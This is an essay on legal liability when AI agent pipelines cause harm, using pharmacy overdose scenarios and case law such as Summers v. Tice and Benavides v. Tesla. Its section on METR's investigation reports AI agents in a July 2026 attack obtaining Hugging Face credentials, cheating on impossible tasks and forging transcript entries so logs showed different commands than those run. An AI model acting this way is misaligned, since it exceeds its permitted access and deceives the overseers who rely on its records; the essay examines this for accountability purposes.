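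Reruns that change one part at a time fail in variant 2 for the same reason as the but-for test. The expert should instead run four versions: with both faults, with each fault alone, and with neither. If only the version with neither fault is safe, each fault was enough on its own to cause the overdose. Testing every combination of ten possible faults would take 1,024 versions. The expert would still need the log to distinguish variant 2 from variant 3, where the pharmacy dispensed on one faulty order and rejected its duplicate, because the overdose occurs in the same three versions in both variants.

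These figures also don't show that the developer was careless. An expert would need about 390,000 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference mentioned earlier, between 3 misreadings per 10,000 orders and 2. The comparison also requires a carefully trained model, which doesn't exist.

### Whether a rerun reproduces the accident

A replay is evidence about the accident only if the restored pipeline behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored them and compared what happened next with the original runs. The saved copies were identical byte for byte, but 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

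The saved state didn't include the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring that position removed every divergence. Before this fix, five copies of each state had agreed with one another every time, so an expert who checked only whether the reruns were consistent would have missed the problem.

The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final outcome never changed, so it doesn't show that such errors would mislead a court. It does suggest that any expert should first check whether the *unaltered* pipeline reproduces the original run.

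For many accidents, nobody will be able to run that check. The developer may have retired the model by the time of the trial, and the database will have changed unless someone saved a copy. An expert also can't send real orders to a pharmacy 100 times, so they need a simulated pharmacy, and the other side can dispute how realistic it is.

### METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders could learn from the records of the July 2026 attack. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

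The investigators could often say which agent did what. They identified the agent that started the main message board and the one that found working Hugging Face credentials. To check how complete their data was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

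They also found a contributing cause outside the agents. Many of the hacking tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that the task is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs.

Other parts of the record were less reliable. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and none gave the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The false entries METR found were obvious small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

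The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had given a misleading account.

METR's report doesn't settle the issues that would decide a negligence claim. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

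This case was easier than the pharmacy's in some ways. Nearly all of the agents ran on two OpenAI models, so mistaking one agent for another wouldn't have meant blaming the wrong company. METR also had OpenAI's cooperation, whereas a patient would be asking for records from companies she was suing. OpenAI could, however, remove confidential information from the report.

### Logging rules and agent identity

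Srinivasan, who is mainly concerned with agents that choose other agents while running, wants regulators to require a log entry every time one agent hands work to another. Each entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. If one company's agent reported a ten-day total dose and another company's agent treated it as a daily dose, investigators could use the entries to find where the misreading occurred and identify both companies.

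The names are useful only if nobody can fake them, so Srinivasan also proposes giving every agent a verifiable identity. Some of the technology exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' decisions and tool calls, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent identity in February 2026. But Srinivasan points out that no law requires companies to use these tools.

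A bill in Congress would only partly address this problem. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to write standards for securing agents, including tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of an organisation's agents. Tamper-proof logs would help with the false entries that METR found, as long as the system records each action somewhere the agent can't reach. The bill would apply the standards to federal agencies and press federal contractors to meet them, but they would be voluntary for most organisations, so a private pharmacy could ignore them.

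The EU AI Act is stricter. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, those systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A dosing agent would probably count as high-risk if it were a medical device that an outside body had to assess. But the Act doesn't require the log entry for each handoff that Srinivasan wants, and these rules don't require a database company to keep logs if it is neither a provider nor a deployer of the system.

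Storing logs is cheap, though companies often object to the cost of logging. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis studied averaged about 14,000 tokens, or very roughly 60 kilobytes of text. At that size, a year's logs for 50 million prescriptions would take up 3 terabytes and cost $75 a month to store at $25 per terabyte. Saving the whole conversation again at every step might multiply that by 30, to $2,250 a month, which is still a small sum for so many prescriptions. Getting several companies' systems to produce matching records would cost more, and so would paying experts to read them after an accident.

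Privacy is the more serious objection to requiring every agent to record what it receives. A pharmacy agent's full log contains patients' names, illnesses and medicines, and the rule would copy those details to every company in the chain. One compromise is for the pharmacy to keep the full text while the other companies keep only a fingerprint of each message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. A court could then check that the pharmacy's copy had not been altered.

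The pharmacy must also decide how long to keep the text. European data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, while an injured patient in England usually has three years to sue. The pharmacy could delete ordinary logs after six months and keep those for any order that led to a correction or complaint. But if a patient first connected her injury to the overdose a year later, the log would already have been deleted.

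## Who bears the loss when the cause cannot be proved

If the log is gone by the time the patient sues, it may be impossible to learn which component failed. In **Variant 6**, the patient again receives ten times the right dose. Either the model misread a unit or the database supplied a corrupted entry, but not both. The developer had never tested how its model handled units, and the database company had stopped checking its entries, so each was careless in a way that could have caused the overdose. The pharmacy took reasonable care. It deleted the log after six months, as it did with all its logs, and by then the developer had retired the model and the database company had overwritten its old entries.

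Suppose the two explanations are equally likely. The patient has to show that a particular company more likely than not caused her injury, and a 50 per cent chance is not quite enough. She loses against both companies, although both were careless and one of them certainly injured her. American and English courts have made narrow exceptions for claimants in her position.

### Two careless hunters

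*Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, involved three men hunting quail. A bird flew up between Charles Summers and his two companions, who both fired towards him from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. His companions were using the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose gun had injured the eye.

The court held each man liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he hadn't caused it. Both had been careless towards Summers, and if each could avoid liability by blaming the other, Summers would have no remedy. Variant 6 fits this reasoning well. The patient can sue both companies, prove that both were careless and collect her $1,000,000 from either.

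Her claim would fail if the database company had checked its entries properly and any corruption came from a disk failure that no reasonable check would have caught. Only the developer would then have been careless. If the corrupted entry caused the overdose, nobody would be liable in negligence, but shifting the burden of proof would make the developer pay anyway. The argument in *Summers* was that careless people should bear the uncertainty rather than their victim, and it doesn't work when one of the parties who may have caused the harm was careful. The California Courts of Appeal (1964) refused to apply the rule in another case, describing the hunters as "clearly culpable".

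A longer pipeline makes the rule harder to use. If a careful clinician might have sent an ambiguous request, or an unknown company's sub-agent might have changed the figure, the patient cannot show that everyone who could have caused the overdose was careless and is in court.

### Market share

Judith Sindell blamed her bladder tumour on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later neither Sindell nor the companies could tell which of them had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply *Summers* as it stood, because the appeal involved only five makers and the one that had made the pills might not be among them.

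They created a new rule instead. If Sindell sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born. The court later held, in *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), that 10 per cent of the market was not a substantial share. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) it confirmed that each maker pays only its own share, so the claimant does not recover the shares of companies missing from the case.

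The rule works by averaging across cases. If 1,000 women each lose $1,000,000 and one company sold 10 per cent of the pills, that company pays $100,000 in each case, or $100 million in total, which is roughly the harm its own pills did. But the two amounts match only if every company's pills were equally dangerous.

AI models rarely meet that condition. Suppose one developer has 20 per cent of the market for dosing models, and its model misreads 9 orders in 10,000. Another has 80 per cent, and its model misreads 1 in 10,000. In 100,000 orders, the smaller developer's model makes 18 of the 26 errors, or 69 per cent. Under *Sindell*, its developer would pay only 20 per cent of the damages, and the larger developer would pay for some of the harm the smaller one caused.

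In variant 6 there is no market to divide, because the model and the database do different jobs. Both took part in every order the pharmacy handled, so sales figures can't be used to work out which one failed. The rule would fit better if several hosting companies ran copies of the same downloadable model and the patient didn't know whose copy had handled her order. Even then, the copies might not err equally often, because hosts sometimes compress a model or add their own instructions.

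### Increasing the risk

English courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos at different times. Medical experts could not identify which exposure had started the disease. The House of Lords held that a worker needed to prove only that an employer had materially increased the risk.

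In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords extended this rule to a man who had also exposed himself to asbestos while self-employed. So the English exception, unlike the rule in *Summers*, doesn't require every possible cause to be a defendant's wrongful act. The Lords also limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament removed that limit within months, but only for mesothelioma.

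Suppose the developer's carelessness added 3 tenfold errors for every 10,000 orders and the database company's added 1. Under *Barker*, the developer would pay $750,000 and the database company $250,000. Under the ordinary rule, a court that accepted these statistics would find a 75 per cent chance that the developer was responsible and make it pay everything. When the rates are known and there are only two suspects, one will nearly always be more likely than not to be the cause. An exception matters more when nobody knows the rates, or when three suspects have, say, 40, 35 and 25 per cent chances of being the cause and the ordinary rule clears them all.

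An English court probably would not apply *Fairchild* to variant 6. The Lords were responding to a limit of medical science, whereas here somebody could have found the cause if the log had survived. They also preserved *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), in which too much oxygen was one of five possible causes of a premature baby's blindness and the claimant had to prove that it was the actual cause. Lord Hoffmann explained in *Barker* that the competing causes must work in the same way for *Fairchild* to apply. A misread unit and a corrupted entry look like different mechanisms, although a claimant could describe both as "a wrong number reaching the order".

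### Inferring fault from the accident

Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court inferred that the warehouse's staff had been careless, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

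The inference is usually used to show that a known party was careless, which the patient in variant 6 can already prove. It is also weak against a model developer, because a misreading alone doesn't suggest carelessness. In the figures used earlier, two out of three misreadings would have occurred even with careful training.

*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), on which the Supreme Court of California relied in *Summers*, extended the inference to a group. A patient woke from an operation with an unexplained injury, and the court required everyone involved in the operation to explain it. A surgical team works in one room, and somebody there probably knows what happened. The developer and the database company never saw the order being filled, so demanding an explanation from them is less likely to produce one.

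*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be more useful. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California court shifted the burden of proof on causation to the motel, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. A pharmacy that carelessly omitted a pharmacist's check would be in a similar position, because the pharmacist might have caught the wrong dose and would have left a record.

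### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats variant 6 differently. It makes the manufacturer of a finished product liable without fault for defective components as well, so a patient may not need to know which component failed.

Software counts as a product, even when it runs on a remote server. Information does not, but a digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer agreed to the connection. The European Union's explanatory recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. A dose-limit database that an agent consults before every order looks much the same, so the exclusion for information may not protect the database company.

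| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy that built its own agent | Manufacturer, even if it built the agent only for its own use |
| Pharmacy that merely uses a finished agent | Not a manufacturer; the company that sold the agent under its own name is |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component; liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective |
| Database company | Same as the model developer, if the database counts as a component |
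| Importer or authorised representative | Also liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Clinician | Not covered; national negligence law applies |

In variant 6, the pharmacy built the agent, and an agent that orders ten times the right dose doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The patient can recover damages from the pharmacy no matter which component was at fault. If the pharmacy then tries to recover the money from the developer or the database company, it has to prove which component was at fault without the missing log.

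She may still need to sue the component makers, for instance if the pharmacy is insolvent. Under Article 10, she must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume a defect or causation in certain listed circumstances unless the defendant proves otherwise.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Effect in variant 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Doubtful, since the companies no longer have the records |
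| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | Applies if the law required the product to keep logs and it had no means of doing so |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect | Strong against the whole agent; weak against either component, because only one malfunctioned |
| The product is defective, and the defect typically causes this kind of damage | Causation | Could apply to both companies if other evidence shows that both products were defective |
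| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Depends on whether an even chance is "likely" |

The presumption of causation in the fourth row could produce much the same result as *Summers* without any proof of carelessness. Suppose surviving test reports show that the model often misread units, and other customers' records show that the database often served corrupted entries. Each defect typically leads to wrong doses, so a court could presume that each caused this overdose, and neither company could disprove the presumption. Under Article 12, the court could hold them jointly and severally liable, meaning the patient could collect the whole sum from either.

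The last row is harder to apply because the directive doesn't define "likely". According to the recitals, the aim is to relieve claimants of the "high degree of probability" that national courts often require. In a country where judges normally want near certainty, accepting a 51 per cent chance would make claims much easier to prove. In Ireland, which already uses the balance of probabilities, it would change almost nothing, so a patient there would want a court to accept a lower probability. Probably only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this.

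Article 9 of the directive may help the patient before she needs any presumption. Once she has made a plausible case, she can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, but the defendant may have to compile scattered records and present them in an understandable form. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so a patient who wants the developer's records has good reason to sue the developer as well, even if the pharmacy could pay.

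Article 13 prevents a defendant from reducing what it owes the patient by blaming a third party. In variant 4, the clinician's muted warnings would not reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective. A stranger's attack on the agent would not reduce it either if the agent's vulnerability was the defect. The patient's own carelessness can still reduce liability. Component makers also have defences, for example that the pharmacy's design or instructions caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time.

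The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update can make an old model count as a new product.

Member states also have to put the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, while Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. At least four states will therefore be ready. In a state that is late, a patient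 generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, and may have to rely on the old law or sue the state for her loss.

National laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and doubts that the directive allows this.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Only natural persons can claim under the Product Liability Directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data files. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for lost money. Neither the man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos nor a company like Hugging Face would get anything under the directive. They would usually have to prove fault and causation under national law.

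The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease the burden of proof on people harmed by AI systems. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the victim had sued. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and showed that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

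This would have helped the patient where careless training accounts for only one misreading in three. A court might have accepted those odds as "reasonably likely" and left the developer to prove otherwise. The proposal would have helped her less in variant 6, because she can show that the agent's order injured her but not that the model's reading did.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it expected no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, connects the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal. The Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

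Kokalari's argument doesn't help victims much, because the AI Act regulates companies and gives injured people no right to damages. A better defence of the withdrawal is that the Product Liability Directive now covers most physical injuries. The strongest case for a new law concerns harm done during testing, which the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants such a law to cover. A model that escapes from a test may not yet be on the market or in service, and its victims may be businesses. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), also thinks people and businesses are not fully protected from large companies' experiments.

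### Paying for harm that someone else caused

One of the two companies in variant 6 didn't cause the patient's injury, but if a court shifts the burden of proof to both, that company may have to pay because it can't prove its innocence. Justice Richardson made this objection in his dissent in *Sindell*, where a company might pay even though it was "much more likely than not" that it had played no part. New York's highest court went further than *Sindell* in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), and made DES makers pay their share even if they could prove that a particular woman's mother had not taken their pills.

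Defenders of presumptions reply that since someone has to bear the uncertainty, it should be the party holding the records. Suppose only the pharmacy knows what its log contains. Under the ordinary rule, a pharmacy whose log would prove its fault is better off if the log disappears. A presumption removes that advantage, because the pharmacy would be liable whether it lost the log or produced it, and a pharmacy with a favourable log will make sure to keep it.

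This is a good argument for shifting the burden to a company that held the decisive records or should have kept them, but it doesn't justify every shift. The judges in *Summers* said defendants are ordinarily better placed to explain an accident, but in *Sindell* the Supreme Court of California conceded that nothing showed the two hunters knew more than their victim. In variant 6, a presumption against the developer and the database company makes one of them pay for the pharmacy's decision about when to delete its log, which neither of them controlled.

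The Product Liability Directive makes the pharmacy pay first, which puts the risk of a missing log on the company that chose how long to keep it. That may still be hard on a pharmacy that deleted the log to comply with data protection law. Legislators could reduce this conflict by setting a retention period for such logs that is long enough for most patients to discover an injury.

The objection also depends on how the companies divide the damages. Take 400 overdoses like variant 6, each costing $1,000,000, with the rates used for *Barker*. The developer probably caused about 300 of them and the database company about 100. If they split the damages for each overdose equally, each company pays $200 million and the database company overpays by $100 million. If they split them three to one, they pay $300 million and $100 million, which matches the harm each did overall, although each still pays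 towards injuries the other caused. To divide damages this way, a court would need reliable failure rates, which it could estimate from orders whose logs survived.

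## Whether one harm can be divided among the parties

Once a court has found several parties liable, by proof or with the help of a presumption, it has to decide how much each pays. Under the older rules, a claimant who had been slightly careless got nothing, and a wrongdoer who had paid for everything often couldn't recover any of it from the others. In *Apportionment in Private Law*, Kit Barker describes how civil liability moved fairly quickly from this "all-or-nothing" approach to a shared one.

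### Separate injuries and single injuries

Courts can divide some harm by cause. Suppose the model's misreading gives the patient too much of one drug in March, which damages her kidneys, and a corrupted database entry gives her too much of another in June, which damages her hearing. The developer pays for the kidney damage and the tool provider for the hearing damage. If either company goes bankrupt, the other owes nothing extra.

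A single injury is sometimes divisible too. Schachtman Law's *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities* discusses the second Restatement's rule, which divides damages by cause if the harms are distinct or there is a reasonable basis for determining what each cause contributed. Suppose the model's error doubles the dose and the database's error multiplies it by five, so the patient receives ten times the right amount. Doctors testify that a double dose is harmless, a fivefold dose causes $400,000 of damage and a tenfold dose causes $1,000,000.

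Without the model's error, the patient would still have lost $400,000, so the developer caused only the other $600,000. Without the database's error, she would have lost nothing, so the tool provider caused the full $1 million. The tool provider therefore owes the $400,000 alone, and the two companies share responsibility for the $600,000. If they share it equally, the developer pays $300,000 and the tool provider pays $700,000. A court needs good medical evidence to divide the harm this way, and American courts have usually made the party that wants the division prove it.

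In the numbered dosing variants, one overdose causes one injury, and no doctor could say which part of the injury came from the misreading. Lawyers call such harm indivisible. Courts divide the damages according to how responsible each party was, a method known as comparative responsibility.

### How a jury sets the percentages

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a separate volume on apportionment, published in 2000, after nearly every state had adopted some form of comparative liability. Section 8 gives two factors for assigning percentages:

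- the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including whether the person knew about the risk or was indifferent to it, and whether they intended the harm
- the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm

The official comments use "responsibility" instead of "fault" because some parties are liable without fault. They also reject "shares of causation" because the phrase wrongly implies that an indivisible injury can be divided by cause. On this view, a share calculated from structural equations is at most evidence about the second factor.

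The first factor lets a jury distinguish parties that the formulas treat alike, such as the tool provider and the clinician in variant 4, if one behaved much worse than the other. But section 8 has no rule for combining the factors, so two jurors who agree on every fact can still choose different numbers.

Suppose the pharmacy was careless too, because it let its agent order drugs without a pharmacist's check. A jury assigns 40 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 per cent to the pharmacy, 20 per cent to the tool provider and 10 per cent to the clinician. The tool provider then turns out to be insolvent.

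### Who covers an insolvent party's share

| Rule | Developer | Pharmacy | Clinician | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reallocation | $500,000 | $375,000 | $125,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under **several liability**, each party owes only its own share, so the patient bears the missing $200,000.

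Under **joint and several liability**, the patient can collect the full $1,000,000 from any solvent party. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes Pennsylvania's traditional version, in which a claimant could pursue one wrongdoer for the entire judgment but, once paid, couldn't pursue the others. If the clinician pays the full amount, she has to recover what she can from the developer and the pharmacy.

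**Reallocation** spreads the missing share over the solvent parties in proportion to their responsibility. Those three parties bear 80 percent of the responsibility, and the developer bears half of that, so it pays half the loss.

The Restatement sets out five versions of these rules without choosing one, because the states disagree. Florida mostly uses several liability. Texas makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility is above 50 per cent. California applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills and several liability to pain and suffering. In a California negligence case, if $600,000 of the patient's loss were economic, she would recover all of that and 80 per cent of the remaining $400,000, or $920,000 in total. English law and the EU's product liability rules use joint and several liability.

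The argument for joint and several liability is that each party caused the whole injury and the patient did nothing wrong. The argument against it is that a clinician with 10 per cent of the responsibility may have to pay ten times her share because a company she never dealt with is insolvent. Reallocation seems the best fit for pipelines. The pharmacy chose the database company and, unlike the patient, could have checked whether it was insured. The clinician still pays $25,000 towards that company's share, but reallocation limits her extra cost.

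The missing party may also be a criminal nobody can find, such as a stranger who hides an instruction in a letter that the agent reads. Several liability could then leave the patient with very little compensation. Section 14 of the Restatement deals with this by making a party that failed to guard against an intentional wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

### Benavides v. Tesla

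In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

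Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. McGee had settled and wasn't a defendant, but Florida lets jurors assign a share to people outside the case. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* gives the losses as $35 million for Benavides Leon's mother, $24 million for her father and $70 million for Angulo.

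| | Amount | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' losses | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo's losses | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

McGee's share of the compensation is $86.43 million. The claimants keep whatever he paid them in the settlement, but they can't collect the rest of his share from Tesla. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million in compensation, probably minus the settlement.

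Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was the only cause. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had rejected the idea that his admitted carelessness settled the matter. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) quotes her as relying on his testimony "that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision". McGee's carelessness was thus partly a result of the product's design and marketing, so the two shares would be hard to measure separately even with perfect records.

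Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed. In July, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supported the company, arguing that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of such reckless driving. If the court accepts that no reasonable design would have prevented the crash, Tesla's share should be zero rather than just reduced.

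The percentages also affect the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court at least to limit these to three times the net compensation (the part Tesla has to pay), or about $128 million. Three times the full compensation would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. If the states' reading is right, each percentage point moved from Tesla to McGee would save Tesla $1.29 million in compensation and $3.87 million in punitive damages.

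The same split would have had a harsher effect if McGee himself had been hurt and had sued Tesla. As Marquette University Law School points out, most states would have given him nothing, because he bore most of the responsibility. A few, including California, would have let him recover 33 per cent of his loss.

### Settlements leave no percentages

Benavides is unusual because it produced public figures for how responsibility was divided. In February 2023 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine that was blocking a California motorway, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company had settled the resulting lawsuit by early September 2026. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the terms are confidential and that Tesla has usually settled such cases shortly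 before a jury would hear them. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes another quiet settlement a few months earlier. The families who sued Character.AI and Google also settled, so nobody knows how a jury would have divided responsibility between the chatbot company and its supplier.

A jury in a newer Texas case could also divide responsibility by percentage. Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, reports that the family of a 76-year-old woman has sued Tesla and the driver whose car crashed into her home. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Tesla would owe a third of the damages if the jury assigned it 33 per cent of the responsibility,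 and all of them if the jury assigned it 51 per cent.

A settlement with one party can change what the others owe. Suppose the clinician settles with the patient for $50,000, and the jury then sets damages at $1 million and assigns her 10 per cent of the responsibility. Some states deduct what she paid, which leaves $950,000 for the others. The Restatement deducts her $100,000 share, which leaves $900,000, so the patient loses the $50,000 difference between that share and the settlement.

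### Contribution, indemnity and caps

A party that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through **contribution**. **Indemnity** shifts the whole loss to another party. For example, an employer who has paid for an employee's careless act may be entitled to indemnity from the employee. Businesses also often promise each other indemnity by contract. Such contracts don't bind the patient, but they can determine which company ultimately bears the loss.

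Model developers' standard terms protect them well. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or strict product liability, and neither owes consequential damages. Anthropic indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims by injured people. Customers are responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and whether a human needs to review them.

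The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has a similar 12-month cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to applications they build with its models, which would include the pharmacy's agent, and the cap doesn't apply to that indemnity. A later version took effect in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, it keeps the 12-month cap and OpenAI's intellectual property indemnity.

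OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for supervising agents appropriately and for the actions agents take on their behalf. Users also connect third-party apps at their own risk. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which could help it argue for a smaller share of the responsibility if a pharmacy had used its model to calculate doses. Tool providers have their own terms, and much free software uses the MIT licence, which disclaims all liability.

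To see how far contracts can move the loss, suppose the pharmacy paid the developer $60,000 in the past year. The patient collects her $1,000,000 from one of the two companies, which then seeks contribution from the other and from the clinician. The court spreads the insolvent tool provider's share as before.

| Contract between developer and pharmacy | Patient collects from | Developer bears | Pharmacy bears | Clinician bears |
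|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms | Either company | $500,000 | $375,000 | $125,000 |
| Each side's liability capped at $60,000 | Pharmacy | $60,000 | $815,000 | $125,000 |
| Each side's liability capped at $60,000 | Developer | $815,000 | $60,000 | $125,000 |
| Pharmacy indemnifies developer, with no cap | Either company | $0 | $875,000 | $125,000 |

With a mutual cap, the final loss depends mostly on whom the patient chooses to collect from. If she collected from the pharmacy, the developer would bear $60,000 whether the jury assigned it 40 or 60 per cent. With an uncapped indemnity, the developer bears nothing, whatever the percentages.

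These results assume that courts enforce the terms as written. A pharmacy could argue that contribution is a separate right that the cap doesn't cover, although Anthropic's wording extends to tort claims in any form. The pharmacy has a better argument against an indemnity, because many American courts require clear language before they make one company pay for another's negligence, and OpenAI's clause on customer applications doesn't mention OpenAI's negligence. English law also lets businesses limit contribution by contract.

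Defenders of such terms usually argue that a company selling cheap access to a model can't insure every use its customers make of it, while a pharmacy knows its own risks and can buy cover. That argument is reasonable for a hospital chain that negotiates its contract, but less convincing for a small pharmacy that clicked to accept standard terms, especially if the fault was a misreading that only the developer could fix.

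A cap has less effect under several liability because the patient collects the developer's $400,000 share directly from the developer. No company has paid more than its share, so none can recover contribution from another. An indemnity would still shift the $400,000 cost to the pharmacy.

### Whether the percentages are facts

When a jury assigns a party 33 per cent of the responsibility for a harm, it is making a judgement, not measuring a quantity such as a speed or a dose. The jury in Benavides deliberated for less than a day and divided responsibility into very nearly one third and two thirds. A jury can be right or wrong about some of the facts behind such a split, such as whether a company knew about a risk, but it must also decide how heavily to weigh that knowledge against a driver's carelessness.

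Judges who agree on the facts can also divide responsibility very differently. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus in Scotland and a car hit her. The trial judge held her 90 per cent responsible for her own injuries. The appeal court reduced her share to 70 per cent, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50 per cent by three votes to two. On a loss of $1,000,000, she would have received $100,000, $300,000 and $500,000 under the three rulings respectively.

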